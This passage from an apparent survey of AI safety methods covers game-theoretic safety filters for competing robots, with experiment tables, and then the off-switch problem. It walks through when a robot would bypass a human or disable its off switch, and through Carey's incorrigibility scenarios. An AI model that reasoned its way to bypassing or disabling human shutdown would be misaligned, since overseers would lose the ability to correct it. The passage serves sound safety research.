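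They prove that if both players have perfect filters, any Nash equilibrium of the filtered game is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game among policies that choose only safe actions. The filter leaves a safe policy's actions unchanged, so a player who could gain by switching to another safe policy in the original game could make the same gain in the filtered game, which would contradict the equilibrium. The theorem does not cover an opponent who is willing to take risks.

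In the main experiment, two simulated four-legged robots raced to reach each other's end of a small field without falling, leaving the field or causing a collision. Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four other methods: ending the episode at a violation, penalising violations, CPO and a Lagrangian method. They also tested each of the four with S2C's filter added at deployment. In a second game, one robot attacked and the other defended. The table gives average win rates, followed by the share of games without a violation.

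| Method | Same roles | Attack and defence |
|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5%; 90.0% | 77.5%; 87.9% |
| Early termination | 56.0%; 84.2% | 68.1%; 69.7% |
| Early termination, filter added later | 51.3%; 87.6% | 46.0%; 69.1% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2%; 69.1% | 63.0%; 67.6% |
| Lagrangian, filter added later | 44.6%; 91.5% | 49.5%; 75.7% |

Adding the filter after training made most policies safer but didn't make them competitive. In the attack-and-defence game, it cut the early-termination policy's win rate by 22 percentage points. These policies had never trained with the filter and kept proposing actions that it rejected. This is the reverse of dependence, where a policy trained with the filter does worse without it. Wu and colleagues don't report how S2C's own policies do without the filter.

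The strongest opponent in the pool beat S2C by a net 11 percentage points in the game with equal roles, compared with 54 to 75 points for the other methods. But the pool contained only the nine methods, none of them trained specifically to beat S2C. An attacker trained specifically against the gameplay filter broke it in 97% of simulated games, so 11 points is best read as a lower limit on how exploitable S2C is.

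On a real robot playing against a person, S2C reached the target in 7 of 10 attacking trials and held the line in 7 of 10 defending trials. It avoided violations in 8 attacking trials and 9 defending trials. Early termination succeeded in 5 attacking trials and 6 defending trials, which is not a large difference with ten trials per role. S2C's violations show that the learned filter falls short of the perfect one in the theorem.

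### Agents that can refuse an override

In all these methods, the safety policy can take control without the task policy's cooperation, but a more capable agent might be able to prevent the override. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) distinguishes several ways to keep an agent from resisting, including ignorance and uncertainty. Under ignorance, the agent behaves as if no interruption will come, as a Q-learner does. Under uncertainty, the agent isn't sure of its own objective and treats an interruption as information about it.

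Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse uncertainty with a one-shot game. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but doesn't know the value $U$ of its planned action. It can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off for a value of 0, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. With $\pi^H(U)$ for the probability that the human lets it go ahead, the robot's incentive to wait is

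$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big] - \max\{\mathbb{E}[U],\,0\}.$$

A rational human allows the action exactly when $U$ is positive. Waiting therefore lets the robot keep the good outcomes and avoid the bad ones, so $\Delta$ is never negative. $\Delta$ is positive if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the robot is about to cross the bridge, and the human can see whether the bridge will hold. Crossing is worth 10 if it holds and −90 if it doesn't. Waiting is better if the human's error rate, in either direction, is below the value in the last column.

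| Robot's estimate that the bridge will fail | Cross at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 9.5 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.99 | 0.9% |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | never better |

The more certain the robot is, the fewer human errors it takes to make bypassing the human worthwhile. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version for a robot whose belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

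$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\Big] - |\mu|\Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track the action's real value. The second is what the robot would lose if the human pressed the button at random. Some distrust of the human is sensible, as with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool and shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

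A designer can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because the robot would then choose badly among its options. The model also assumes that the robot can get information only from the human's decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch first, find out about the bridge and then decide for itself.

The main reply is Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a human's objective by interacting with the human. Carey gives scenarios in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of the reward removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. In the simple case in the last row of the table, somebody forgot to include the possibility that the bridge fails. The robot therefore expects no benefit from waiting, and any chance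 of human error gives it a reason to bypass the human, even though the same omission is why the override is needed.

This is a serious objection, because people want an off switch largely as protection against design mistakes. Carey argues for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly. A safety filter that the task policy can't disable is closer to this idea, though its model of the danger still has to be right.

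Later papers keep the link between uncertainty and deference but specify more of the conditions. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent shuts down when it should if several assumptions hold, including that the human never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the human has observed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that the robot never disables the switch when the human is fully rational, but that with a less rational human it leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies a repeated version in which an agent learns when to ask for oversight and a human learns when to provide it. It gives conditions under which the agent can't gain from more autonomy at the human's expense.
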